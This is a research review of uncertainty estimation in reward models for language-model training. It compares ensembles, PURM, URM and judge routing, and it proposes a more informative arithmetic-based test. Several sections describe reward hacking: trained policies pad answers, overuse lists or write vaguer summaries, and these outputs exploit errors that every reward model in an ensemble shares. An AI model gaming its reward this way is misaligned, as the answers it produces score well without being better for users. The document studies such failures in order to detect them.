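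Later experiments support that suspicion. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pre-trained the same language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Their scores diverged on answers that were selected for high scores or came from a model trained to get them, especially between reward models from different pre-training runs. Given the same 16 candidates, two reward models from different runs gave their top scores to different answers more than half the time. Reward models from the same run tended to overrate the same answers. In one case, every model in an ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

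The members of an ensemble like URME share a base, so low disagreement between them is weak evidence that a score is right. High disagreement is more informative because it appears despite the shared base. The increase on arithmetic is therefore a sign of distance from the ratings data, but the simplified case shows that unusual formatting alone could cause such an increase.

### PURM and an ensemble that showed no rise

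Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested uncertainty on natural text from several fields and got a very different result for ensembles. Their own method, PURM, is a single reward model that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the reward, as URM does for each attribute. It learns from preference pairs and needs no ratings. For two responses, the probability of preferring the first is

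P(1 preferred to 2) = average of 1 / (1 + e^−z),

where z follows a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². Training maximises the probability of the recorded preferences.

PURM avoids the shrinking spread that the Bradley–Terry loss would cause in URM, because it averages the probability before taking the logarithm. Suppose the annotator preferred response 1, but its mean reward is 2 points lower than response 2's. With no spread, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 12%. If the reward difference has a standard deviation of 3, the probability rises to about 28%, so training will increase the spread. If response 1's mean is instead 2 points higher, the same spread lowers the probability from 88% to about 72%, so training will reduce it. PURM therefore learns wider distributions for pairs it ranks wrongly than for pairs it ranks correctly.

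Sun and colleagues don't use σ itself as the uncertainty. They argue that a wide distribution can still be clearly separate from all the others, so they measure how much two distributions overlap. Their measure is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which for two normal distributions is

BC = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × e^(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

The overlap between two distributions is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they separate. The uncertainty of a response is its average overlap with many other responses, and the uncertainty of a dataset is the average overlap over all pairs of responses in it.

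PURM was built from the 8-billion-parameter instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 and trained on four preference datasets, including HelpSteer 2. It was compared with an ensemble of five ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models, with the standard deviation of their rewards used as the uncertainty. A third method, BRME, has several heads that each output a variance.

Reversing the labels on some of the training pairs simulates aleatoric uncertainty. PURM's uncertainty rose as the reversed share approached one half and fell beyond it, which makes sense because the labels were then becoming consistent again, but reversed. The ensemble and BRME didn't follow this pattern. This is not a serious failing in the ensemble, because disagreement between its members is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty.

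Sun and colleagues compared epistemic uncertainty on the Chat category of RewardBench with uncertainty on five datasets: two of mathematics, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. PURM's uncertainty was clearly lower on Chat than on the other five. The ensemble's and BRME's were each about the same on all six. This makes it harder to generalise from URME's increase on arithmetic, but the two ensembles differed in several ways.

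| | URME | Ensemble tested against PURM |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 3 | 5 |
| Training labels | Ratings of single responses | Preference pairs |
| Measure | Largest gap between rewards | Standard deviation of rewards |
| Familiar examples | Conversations from the training data | RewardBench Chat |
| Unfamiliar examples | Bare products | Mathematics, law, Chinese, Japanese |
| Uncertainty on unfamiliar examples | Higher | About the same |

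Ensembles may react to very odd text, such as a bare multiplication problem, but not to more natural changes of subject or language. Alternatively, the choice of training labels may have hidden a real difference.

### Arbitrary offsets can hide a difference

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the offset can vary from prompt to prompt. A reward model could add 5 to the score of every answer to one question and subtract 3 from the score of every answer to another, and its training loss would stay the same. Training on ratings, as in URM, fixes the offset, so URME's reward gap is easier to interpret.

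Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, show how large this effect can be. They scored the pairs in RewardBench with ten reward models that had the same training data and settings. For each pair, they calculated the variance across the models of the better response's score and of the score difference between the better and worse responses. A constant added to both scores cancels out in the difference.

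| RewardBench category | Mean variance of scores | Mean variance of score differences |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The variance of the scores is similar across categories, with the highest only about 30% above the lowest. The variance of the differences between the two responses' scores is 26 times as high for Chat as for Reasoning. These differences vary much less than the individual scores, whereas they would vary more if each model's errors on the two responses were independent. Most of the spread in the scores therefore comes from offsets that both responses share.

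Sun and colleagues measured the standard deviation of raw rewards, so offsets could have hidden a change in disagreement from one dataset to another. They could check this by comparing the members' score differences instead. Until someone does, their flat result is evidence against that measure and weaker evidence against ensembles in general. The result gives no reason to doubt that URME's reward gap rose on arithmetic.

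### Uniform answers look uncertain to PURM

PURM's own result has a different weakness, because the average overlap within a dataset depends on how similar the rewards are as well as how unsure the model is about them. If both standard deviations are 1, two responses with equal mean rewards have an overlap of 1, and two with means 4 apart have an overlap of e^−2, or 0.135.

Suppose a collection contains 100 legal answers of equal quality, and a reward model correctly gives them all the same mean, with a standard deviation of 1. Their average overlap would be 1, the highest possible uncertainty. Reducing every standard deviation to 0.1 would make the model far more confident but leave the overlap at 1. If a second collection were half excellent and half terrible, with means 4 apart and standard deviations of 1, its average overlap would be about 0.56. The model would appear much less uncertain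 on the second collection, although its scores may be equally accurate on both.

Using Chat as the familiar dataset may have increased the contrast. PURM ranked 96.4% of Chat pairs correctly, which suggests that the better and worse answers were usually easy to tell apart and received clearly different rewards. On RewardBench's Chat-Hard category, which also consists of conversations, PURM's accuracy was 50.2%, no better than guessing, so the rewards for paired answers would probably have overlapped much more. Comparing the arithmetic prompts with Chat-Hard would help show whether PURM's uncertainty rises because the subject changes or because the rewards are close together.

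Overlap has an advantage over disagreement. If unfamiliar inputs push a reward model towards a constant output, their reward distributions will overlap more, even if each one is narrow. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that a plausible constant is in some ways more dangerous than an extreme output, because it arouses less suspicion. An ensemble whose members had all learned the same constant would miss this failure. PURM's measure could detect it, but could not distinguish it from a set of answers that really were equally good.

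The measure can also err in the opposite direction, counting an extreme overestimate as a confident judgement. Suppose most rewards lie near 0, every standard deviation is 1, and a reward model wrongly gives one response a mean of 6. That response would have an overlap of only about 0.01 with the others. During reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues compare each new response with up to a million recent ones, so the overlap would rise if the policy began to produce many responses like it.

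PURM still worked better than the alternatives the researchers tried. They trained a policy with 3 billion parameters and subtracted ten times the overlap from each reward. At its best, the policy beat GPT-4o in 54.7% of comparisons, as judged by a smaller OpenAI model. The figure was 49.1% with an ordinary reward model and between 47.0% and 50.3% with the ensemble, depending on how the researchers combined its scores. Performance peaked at step 960 with PURM and at step 640 with the ordinary reward model. Subtracting σ instead of the overlap gave worse results. The overlap can be a useful penalty even if it isn't a clean measure of the reward model's uncertainty.

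### The multiplication test as a sanity check

Lou and colleagues can defend their test by making the weaker claim that it is a sanity check. If a measure of uncertainty did not rise even on bare arithmetic, it would be hard to trust on anything subtler. The flat results for the ensemble and BRME in Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest that passing was not guaranteed.

Passing this sanity check adds very little support to the claim that URM's uncertainty tracks its knowledge, though failing it could have seriously weakened the claim. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose we think it equally likely that the uncertainty tracks knowledge and that it only reacts to unusual text. The chance of a rise on the multiplication items is 90% if it tracks knowledge and 80% if it only reacts to unusual text, since the items are so unusual. A rise then increases the probability that uncertainty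 tracks knowledge from 50% to 53%, whereas no rise would have lowered it to 33%.

The main evidence that URM's uncertainty identifies unreliable scores has to come from experiments other than the arithmetic test. The filtering test linked low uncertainty to accurate scores, and Lou and colleagues' training experiments used natural text from a policy that URM had not been designed to match. In each round of iterative DPO, the policy wrote several responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and URM ranked them to create training pairs. Training on all the pairs made the policy worse, but training on only the half with lower uncertainty improved it. The improved policy also outperformed one trained with a closely matched reward model.

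In their PPO experiment, the trained policy beat its starting version in 60.2% of comparisons when they ignored uncertainty, and did better when they penalised responses with uncertainty above a threshold. They tried thresholds of 10, 30 and 50, and 50 worked best. They suggest that the lower thresholds left too few responses with usable rewards. The result would also fit an uncertainty measure that is good at detecting very strange responses but poor at ranking the rest. Higher uncertainty on bare multiplication problems doesn't give us reason to expect much more than that.

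## Does the test predict reliability on other unfamiliar inputs?

URM's uncertainty rose on one very unusual kind of text. Developers need high uncertainty to identify wrong scores on the inputs a reward model receives in practice. The evidence that it does is weak. Uncertainty is only loosely related to error in reward models, and a policy can exploit errors that every model in an ensemble shares.

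### Finding odd inputs and finding wrong scores

Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 pairs of responses. Of these, 900 come from conversations, and the other 100 each contain a right and a wrong answer to a multiplication problem. The model ranks 150 of the conversation pairs wrongly. It can only guess on the multiplication pairs, so it gets 50 of those wrong, and its overall accuracy is 80%. An oddity detector flags every multiplication pair and nothing else.

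| | Ranked correctly | Ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 750 | 150 |

The detector finds unusual inputs perfectly but misses 150 of the 200 errors. Discarding the flagged pairs raises accuracy only to 83%, and if users never asked about multiplication, the detector would catch no errors. Suppose an error detector also flags 100 pairs, from both kinds of text, and the reward model has ranked 80 of them wrongly. Discarding those pairs raises accuracy to 87%, although this detector would do badly on a test of recognising arithmetic.

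*RewardUQ* uses the same four groups to evaluate reward models. A model counts as confident about a pair if the plausible ranges of the two rewards do not overlap. For example, rewards of 2 ± 0.5 and 1 ± 0.3 give a confident ranking, but widening the first to 2 ± 0.8 makes the ranges overlap. One version of the paper's ranking score takes the share of correct rankings that were confident and subtracts the share of wrong rankings that were confident. If we treat unflagged pairs as confident, the oddity detector scores 0.94 − 0.75 = 0.19 and the error detector scores 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38, compared with about zero for random flags.

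The multiplication test did not measure accuracy, so it provides information only about the rows of such a table and can't distinguish an oddity detector from an error detector.

The result would carry over to other inputs if some general rule connected uncertainty with error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes such a rule, in which a function of the uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be. The paper does not concern language reward models, since its epistemic uncertainty comes from an ensemble of Q-networks, which estimate the long-term reward of an action. But anyone who treats low uncertainty as a sign of a trustworthy score needs a similar assumption. Under it, a highly uncertain score may still be right, but a confident score cannot be badly wrong unless the limit is too loose to be useful.

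### Why a good detector need not find errors

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason why the two tasks differ. Its experiments use image models, not reward models, but the mathematical part of its argument applies to both.

They argue that common measures of epistemic uncertainty estimate regret, which is a model's expected loss minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer response A, and a reward model chooses B. That choice is wrong for 90% of annotators, whereas choosing A would be wrong for only 10%, so the model's regret is 80 percentage points. If only 55% of annotators prefer A, the same mistake has a regret of 10 points, because choosing A would be wrong for 45% of them.

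The best possible score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs is the ratio

p_out(x) / p_in(x),

where p_out(x) and p_in(x) are the probabilities of the input x under the unfamiliar and familiar distributions. Neither the correct label nor the model's prediction appears in this formula. A reward model could judge every unfamiliar input correctly, or every one wrongly, and the ratio would be the same. Even a perfect detector therefore may not find errors.

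Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods of estimating uncertainty. Measuring regret requires knowing how people's labels vary, so they used datasets with several labels per image, such as CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. They ranked the methods by how well each detected unfamiliar images and again by how well each identified regret. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for near shifts and 0.04 for far ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On a group of other image datasets, the median was 0.21. The rankings agreed more closely on a dataset of faces with age estimates, at 0.64 for near shifts and 0.47 for far ones.

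Noise is unlikely to explain the low agreement on CIFAR-10H, because the regret rankings from two training runs correlated at 0.93. The rankings for near and far detection also agreed closely, at 0.92, which suggests that replacing multiplication with a subtler shift would not solve the problem if researchers still measured only detection.

Selective prediction, the kind of test Lou and colleagues used when they filtered out uncertain pairs, did much better. Its ranking of methods correlated with the regret ranking at 0.96 on CIFAR-10H and at a median of 0.81 across the other datasets. The correlation was only 0.25 on one dataset of tree photographs, where most of the expected loss came from disagreement among the annotators, which no model could remove.

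Preference data may resemble the tree photographs, in which case a filtering test could favour a measure that finds disputed pairs over one that finds gaps in the reward model's knowledge.

### Changed questions and changed answers

A multiplication item differs from an ordinary conversation in both its prompt and its response. LeVine and colleagues tested the effect of each by translating the prompts, the summaries or both, and measuring how often a reward model chose the better of two summaries. They also measured calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

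| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Translating the responses reduced accuracy by 6.6 points, more than three times the effect of translating the prompts. It also made the model more overconfident, whereas translating only the prompts slightly improved calibration.

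A policy's responses drift during training, so uncertainty has to rise on unfamiliar responses to be a useful warning. URM's uncertainty might have risen on the multiplication items only because the prompts were unusual, and the test can't rule this out.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect the translated text using only the reward model's outputs. For two responses with rewards r(A) and r(B), they calculated an energy score,

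−log(e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

and treated higher values as less familiar. A random translated example had a higher energy score than a random English one 63% of the time when only the prompt had changed, 73% when only the responses had, and 77% when both had. These rates are better than chance but would be hard to use. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the pairs with translated responses would also flag 71% of the ordinary English pairs.

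Energy can also miss overrated responses, because higher rewards make a pair count as more familiar. Rewards of 1 and 0 give an energy of −1.3, while rewards of 5 and 4 give −5.3. If a policy finds a response that the reward model greatly overrates, the error itself will make the response look familiar.

In LeVine and colleagues' tests with randomly corrupted words, light corruption of the responses reduced accuracy faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavy corruption, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on clean text.

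The good calibration on heavily corrupted text is weak evidence of skill at judging summaries. LeVine and colleagues point out that the original labels may no longer apply to such text. If both summaries are nonsense, neither is better, so accuracy will be near 50%, and a model that gives each summary a probability of about 50% will be well calibrated without any such skill.

Bare multiplication problems are also very different from ordinary conversation. If URM behaves like the reward model LeVine and colleagues tested, these problems test it where it is most likely to be appropriately uncertain, and it would be dangerously overconfident on responses that differ only slightly from the training data. A policy produces many such responses before it produces anything bizarre. But LeVine and colleagues tested one reward model on one task, and they measured its confidence in choosing between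 two responses, not a predicted variance like URM's or a reward gap like URME's.

### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

Training a policy with an ensemble of reward models can expose errors that all the models share. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors, even though their five reward models came from separately pre-trained language models.

A policy trained for helpfulness used lists in about half of its answers. In the preference data, lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so the annotators showed no clear preference for them. A policy trained to summarise Reddit posts doubled the length of its summaries and copied more from the posts. A policy rewarded for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be false. In each case, all the reward models in the ensemble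 scored the changed outputs higher.

The ensemble still helped. With the largest reward models, the summary chosen by the ensemble of separately pre-trained members beat the policy's ordinary output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a base model and 85.3% for a single reward model. But subtracting the members' disagreement from their average score usually gave no improvement over the average alone, so most of the benefit seems to have come from averaging out individual errors, and little from using disagreement as a warning.

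Subtracting disagreement may not be enough. For example, suppose three reward models have all learned from the same data that longer answers are better, and add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for each extra paragraph.

| Extra paragraphs | Average bonus | Standard deviation | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Disagreement and the average bonus both become five times as large, so the policy still gains by adding paragraphs, even after the penalty. A researcher who plotted only disagreement against length could conclude that the ensemble had detected the shift.

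In this example, all three members learned the same error from the data. The scores from such an ensemble could differ widely on 713 × 4104 and still all be very high for a padded answer.

Gleave and Irving found only a weak correlation between disagreement and error on summaries. They also tested whether disagreement could help choose which comparisons people should label. They selected the comparison with the highest disagreement from each random group of 16 until they had 4,096 labelled comparisons. Reward models trained on these were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly selected comparisons.

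The same experiments include a harmless shift in inputs. Gleave and Irving trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. Their largest model agreed with human labels 64.8% of the time on Reddit and 65.9% on news, a difference well within the margin of error. A detector that flagged every news article would correctly identify the new source but would not help anyone find the model's errors.

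### Closer to the training data, but more disagreement

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that ensemble disagreement rose as responses moved closer to the training data. If disagreement measured distance from those data, it should have fallen. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter policy by direct preference optimisation, using three settings for how strongly to keep it close to its starting point. They then trained each version further on GSM8K word problems, with rewards from three smaller reward models.

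They measured distance by comparing a reward model's internal representation of the policy's responses with the average representation of its training examples. From the weakest setting to the strongest, this distance fell from 0.175 to 0.163, while the average standard deviation of the three rewards rose from 1.80 to 2.09.

This counterexample is interesting but not strong. With only three settings, uncertainty would rise steadily by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues describe measuring distance before the last stage of training and disagreement during it, so the two measurements may describe different responses. They also used ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, so arbitrary offsets could account for part of the disagreement.

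The distance measure could also mislead. A response can be close to the average of the training examples without resembling any of them, just as the centre of a ring is far from every point on it. Sahoo and colleagues still conclude that uncertainty was high because responses left the training distribution, which contradicts their own measurement. The experiment is a good reason to measure distance and disagreement separately, but it doesn't establish how they are usually related.

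### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which combines a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons in writing before giving a verdict. The reward model handles the pairs on which its uncertainty is low, and DeepSeek-R1 judges the rest.

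Their reward model is a close relative of URM. They built it from the 8-billion-parameter instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 and trained it on preference labels from HelpSteer 2. It reads two responses together and outputs one number for how much better the first is, so it has no arbitrary offset. The output is

p = g / u,

where g is the estimated difference in quality and u is the uncertainty. The value of u is close to 1 for pairs that resemble the training data in the network's internal representation and increases as they become less similar. Suppose g is 2. With u at 1, the model gives the first response a probability of 88%, and with u at 1.4, about 81%. Dividing by u can make a verdict less confident but can never reverse it.

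Average uncertainty was higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on held-out HelpSteer 2 pairs, so the measure reacted to natural changes in the data. It also tended to be higher when accuracy was lower. Xu and colleagues report correlations between uncertainty and accuracy of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench on their conference poster. Each ranking is either right or wrong, which limits how strong the correlation can be, but values this weak still mean that many errors were made with low uncertainty.

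A modest correlation can still be useful. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which RM-Bench pairs to send to DeepSeek-R1, sending the same number with each.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, chosen by uncertainty | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
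| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending any pairs to a better judge should raise accuracy, so random selection is an important control. Sending 26.7% of pairs, selected by uncertainty, raised accuracy by 8.6 points. Random selection would have raised it by 5.5 points, so using uncertainty added 3.1 points.

Even this benefit may come largely from recognising the subject of each question. DeepSeek-R1 was 36 points more accurate than the reward model on mathematics and 34 points more accurate on code, but less than 1 point more accurate on safety. A system could therefore do well by sending mathematics and code questions to DeepSeek-R1 and leaving safety questions to the reward model, even if it could not detect which mathematical rankings were wrong.

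Suppose a system sends no safety pairs and a random 40% of the rest. If about a third of the pairs concern safety, it makes the same number of calls as if it sent 26.7% of all pairs. A rough estimate from the published figures puts its accuracy, averaged over the four subjects, at about 76.0%, compared with 76.6% when Xu and colleagues used uncertainty to choose which pairs to send. So subject alone could explain about 2.5 of the 3.1 points.

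Results on RewardBench fit this explanation. When Xu and colleagues sent the judge 42.5% of the pairs, chosen by uncertainty, accuracy on safety rose only from 89.4% to 90.0%, whereas random selection raised it to 91.6%. We would expect this if few of the pairs chosen by uncertainty were about safety. But Xu and colleagues don't report how many pairs came from each subject, so the explanation remains unproven. Comparing uncertainty with random selection within each subject would settle it.

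They also trained policies with the combined judgements. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the policy trained with the reward model alone had a win rate of 28.1%. The win rate was 29.8% when they sent about 18% of comparisons, chosen by uncertainty, to DeepSeek-R1, and 28.5% when they chose a similar share at random. This is encouraging, but differences this small between single policies could be due to chance.

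Uncertainty can therefore be useful even when it predicts individual errors poorly. The benefit also depends on having a judge that is right where the reward model is wrong. A developer without such a judge could discard the uncertain pairs, but the remaining rankings would still contain all the mistakes the reward model made with low uncertainty.

### Overconfidence on harder mathematics

Natural shifts can also occur within mathematics, where a reward model may become too optimistic instead of more cautious. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) studied process reward models, which score unfinished solutions. Developers often interpret such a score as the probability that the policy will reach the right answer.

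To check this interpretation, Park's team had language models continue each unfinished solution many times and counted how often they finished correctly. Two process reward models tended to overestimate the chance of success. The overestimation was worse when the language model was weaker. It was also worse on AIME competition problems, which Park's team treats as out of distribution, than on the more familiar MATH-500.

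Such errors matter when developers use the score to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

Suppose a developer wants a 90% chance of at least one correct answer, and the reward model estimates p at 0.5. The formula gives four attempts. If p is really 0.1, four attempts have only a 34% chance of including a correct answer, and the developer would need 22.

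AIME problems are both harder and less familiar than MATH-500 problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. Some miscalibration is also unavoidable, because the process reward model's input doesn't identify which language model will finish the solution. These reward models also lacked a separate measure of uncertainty like URM's. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that unfamiliar mathematics always makes a reward model less confident.

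### From a synthetic shift to a natural one

None of these studies directly tests whether a reward model's behaviour on a synthetic shift predicts its reliability on a natural one. LeVine and colleagues come closest, finding that translation had about the same effect as corrupting 15% of the words.

This similarity is encouraging for synthetic tests in general, but LeVine and colleagues noticed it only after measuring both shifts. Someone with only the corruption results would not have known whether French corresponded to 5%, 15% or 50% corruption. They also tested only one reward model, so their results can't show whether the model that performs best on corrupted words would also perform best on translated text.

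Multiplication problems are harder to connect with natural shifts than corrupted words are. Researchers can corrupt a real response gradually and look for the level at which the effects match those of a natural shift. Lou and colleagues' multiplication items have no such scale linking them to ordinary responses. Even from a precise measurement of URM's uncertainty on these items, we could not infer how uncertain URM should be about a translated summary or a padded answer, or whether it would score either one correctly.

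## How would one build a more informative test?

A more informative test would change one feature of the prompts at a time and record both whether the reward model ranks answers correctly and how uncertain it is. The following design does this, but it is a proposal based on the evidence about reward models and arithmetic, not a published protocol. Most of it takes little human work, because a program can write and mark the arithmetic.

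### Decide what to claim

A tester should begin by writing down which of three claims the test is for:

- Detection: uncertainty is higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.
- Error prediction: uncertainty is higher on pairs of answers that the reward model ranks wrongly.
- Ranking: the reward model ranks answers to unfamiliar prompts correctly.

To test detection, the tester only needs to know which set each input came from. Testing error prediction also requires knowing which answer is better. Testing ranking requires the same knowledge but no measure of uncertainty. Lou and colleagues' multiplication test provides evidence only about detection.

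The claim also affects which measure of uncertainty to use. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared measures for classifiers and found that none was best for every task. Mutual information, which grows as ensemble members' probabilities spread out, was best at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A measure for discarding doubtful predictions should ideally use the same loss that is used to score them. The best measure for choosing which examples to label next counted disagreement only when it changed the predicted class.

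These measures can rank the same two pairs in opposite orders. In this invented example, three ensemble members each estimate the probability that answer A is better than answer B.

| | Members' probabilities for A | Mutual information | Disagreement about the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 55%, 75%, 95% | 0.079 | 0 |
| Pair 2 | 45%, 55%, 65% | 0.014 | 0.033 |

All three members choose A in pair 1, even though their probabilities differ widely. In pair 2 the probabilities are closer together, but one member chooses B. A tester who picks the measure after looking at the results could make either pair seem more uncertain, so the written claim should state which measure is used.

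The tester should also write down what each explanation predicts. Wu and colleagues did this when they asked why random rewards made Qwen2.5 better at mathematics. Random rewards should also have helped on newly generated problems if the cause was strong mathematical ability, but not if it was leaked answers.

### Build prompts that differ in one respect

Lou and colleagues' arithmetic items differed from their conversations in form, length, role in training, selection and difficulty. Six groups of prompts would help separate the effects of these differences.

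| Group | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard product | 713 * 4104 =? | 2926152 |
| Easy product | 7 * 8 =? or 1000 * 2926 =? | 56 or 2926000 |
| Repetition | Repeat this number: 2926152 | 2926152 |
| Answer supplied | 713 * 4104 = 2926152. 713 * 4104 =? | 2926152 |
| Hard product in prose | 713 * 4104 =? | The product of 713 and 4104 is 2926152. |
| New ordinary question | Which city is the capital of Portugal? | Lisbon |

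The easy products include both short and long answers, because an answer like 56 is much shorter than the answer to a hard product. Multiplying a four-digit number by 1,000 gives a seven-digit answer with almost no calculation.

The repetition group is the closest match to the multiplication group. A tester can offer the same two answers, 2926152 and 2962152, to a multiplication prompt and a repetition prompt. If the reward model reacted only to how the answers look, its uncertainty would be the same for both prompts. Only the prompts differ, and the tester can reduce that difference by using a short instruction in each, such as "Multiply these numbers" and "Repeat this number".

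Supplying the answer in the prompt fills the gap in the model's knowledge and leaves the task almost unchanged. The idea comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which researchers trained language models to predict whether they could answer a question. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, a model with 52 billion parameters predicted an 18% chance that it knew the answer. When the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article, the figure rose to 78%, although the researchers had not trained the model on prompts with articles.

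Uncertainty might rise on hard products because the reward model can't check them. Each comparison below tests a rival explanation.

| Hard products compared with | Rival explanation | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Long easy products | The model reacts to bare numbers | Uncertainty is equal, but accuracy is much higher on the easy products |
| Repetition | The model reacts to random digits | Uncertainty is equal, but accuracy is much higher on repetition |
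| Answer supplied | The model reacts to the multiplication format | Supplying the answer raises accuracy but leaves uncertainty unchanged |
| Hard products in prose | The model reacts to answers without words | Prose lowers uncertainty but doesn't raise accuracy |
| New ordinary questions | The model reacts to short answers or to any new prompt | Uncertainty is equal, but accuracy is much higher on ordinary questions |

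Accuracy appears in every row because a control is useful only if the reward model can do the easier task. If the model ranks only 60% of the repetition pairs correctly, high uncertainty on them is justified.

For a model like URM, the tester should analyse the correctness rating separately from the overall reward, since annotators may disagree about whether a bare number is helpful. For an ensemble, the tester can subtract each member's score for the wrong answer from its score for the correct one, which removes arbitrary offsets, and then take the standard deviation of these differences.

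### Add graded errors and a range of difficulty

The tester should pair each correct answer with several wrong ones. For hard products, these should include one with a wrong first digit, one with a wrong last digit and one with two middle digits swapped, because a model could detect each kind of error by a different method. The tester should report accuracy separately for each kind. An average of 75% could mean that the reward model ranks about three-quarters of the pairs of each kind correctly, or that it always detects a wrong first digit but does no better than chance on swapped middle digits.

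The products should also range from those the reward model nearly always judges correctly to those on which it can only guess. If it guesses on every hard product, its right and wrong rankings differ only by luck, and no measure of uncertainty could separate them. Products of two-digit numbers, or of a two-digit and a three-digit number, may be of intermediate difficulty.

An early test of confidence in arithmetic ran into the same problem. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 after trying smaller models, which got so many problems wrong that stating 0% confidence for every answer would have been reasonably well calibrated.

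### Two earlier uses of arithmetic

Lin and colleagues built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of generated arithmetic task. They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own answers, using about 10,000 examples, mostly addition and subtraction. They tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208.

Their error measure was the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They compared GPT-3 with a baseline that gave every answer the same probability, chosen to fit the training questions. The figures below are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

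| Test questions | GPT-3's stated confidence | Constant baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Several right answers | 22.0 | 34.1 |
| Multiplication and division | 15.5 | 15.3 |

GPT-3 clearly beat the constant baseline on questions with several right answers, where its median accuracy was 65%, against 21% on the training questions. On multiplication and division, its score of 15.5 was no better than the baseline's. Lin and colleagues explain that these questions were only slightly harder than the training ones, so a constant should do fairly well. Without the baseline, 15.5 would have looked like the better of the two results.

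One experiment also tested whether simple features could predict GPT-3's errors. A small statistical model received only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its error was 17.7 on multiplication and division, compared with 12.7 for GPT-3. On questions with several right answers, the simple model did almost as well as GPT-3, with an error of 29.7 compared with 29.0. A test of a reward model should include a similar baseline that uses the length of the text, the proportion of digits and the subject. If this baseline predicts errors as well as the reward model's uncertainty does, the uncertainty adds little information.

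*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* gives a reason to test more than arithmetic. One version of its 52-billion-parameter model learned to predict whether it would answer correctly from trivia questions alone, and another learned from trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word. The following figures give the probability that the model rated a question it could usually answer above one it usually could not, so 0.5 is chance.

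| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |

The model trained only on trivia did better on arithmetic than on trivia, but much worse on the other three subjects. A researcher who tested only arithmetic would have greatly overestimated how well its self-assessment generalised. Self-assessment may be unusually easy in arithmetic because the length of the numbers indicates how hard the question is.

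Even on arithmetic, the probabilities were poor. Their average squared error was 0.194 for the model trained only on trivia and 0.042 for the one trained on all four subjects. The trivia-only model's probabilities separated easy sums from hard ones but did not match how often it got either kind right.

### Choose the measures

Each measure suits a particular claim, and some give good results to a model that has learned nothing.

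| Measure | What it tests | Result without any skill |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Ranking | 50% |
| AUROC for unfamiliar inputs | Detection | 0.5 |
| AUROC for wrong rankings | Error prediction | 0.5 |
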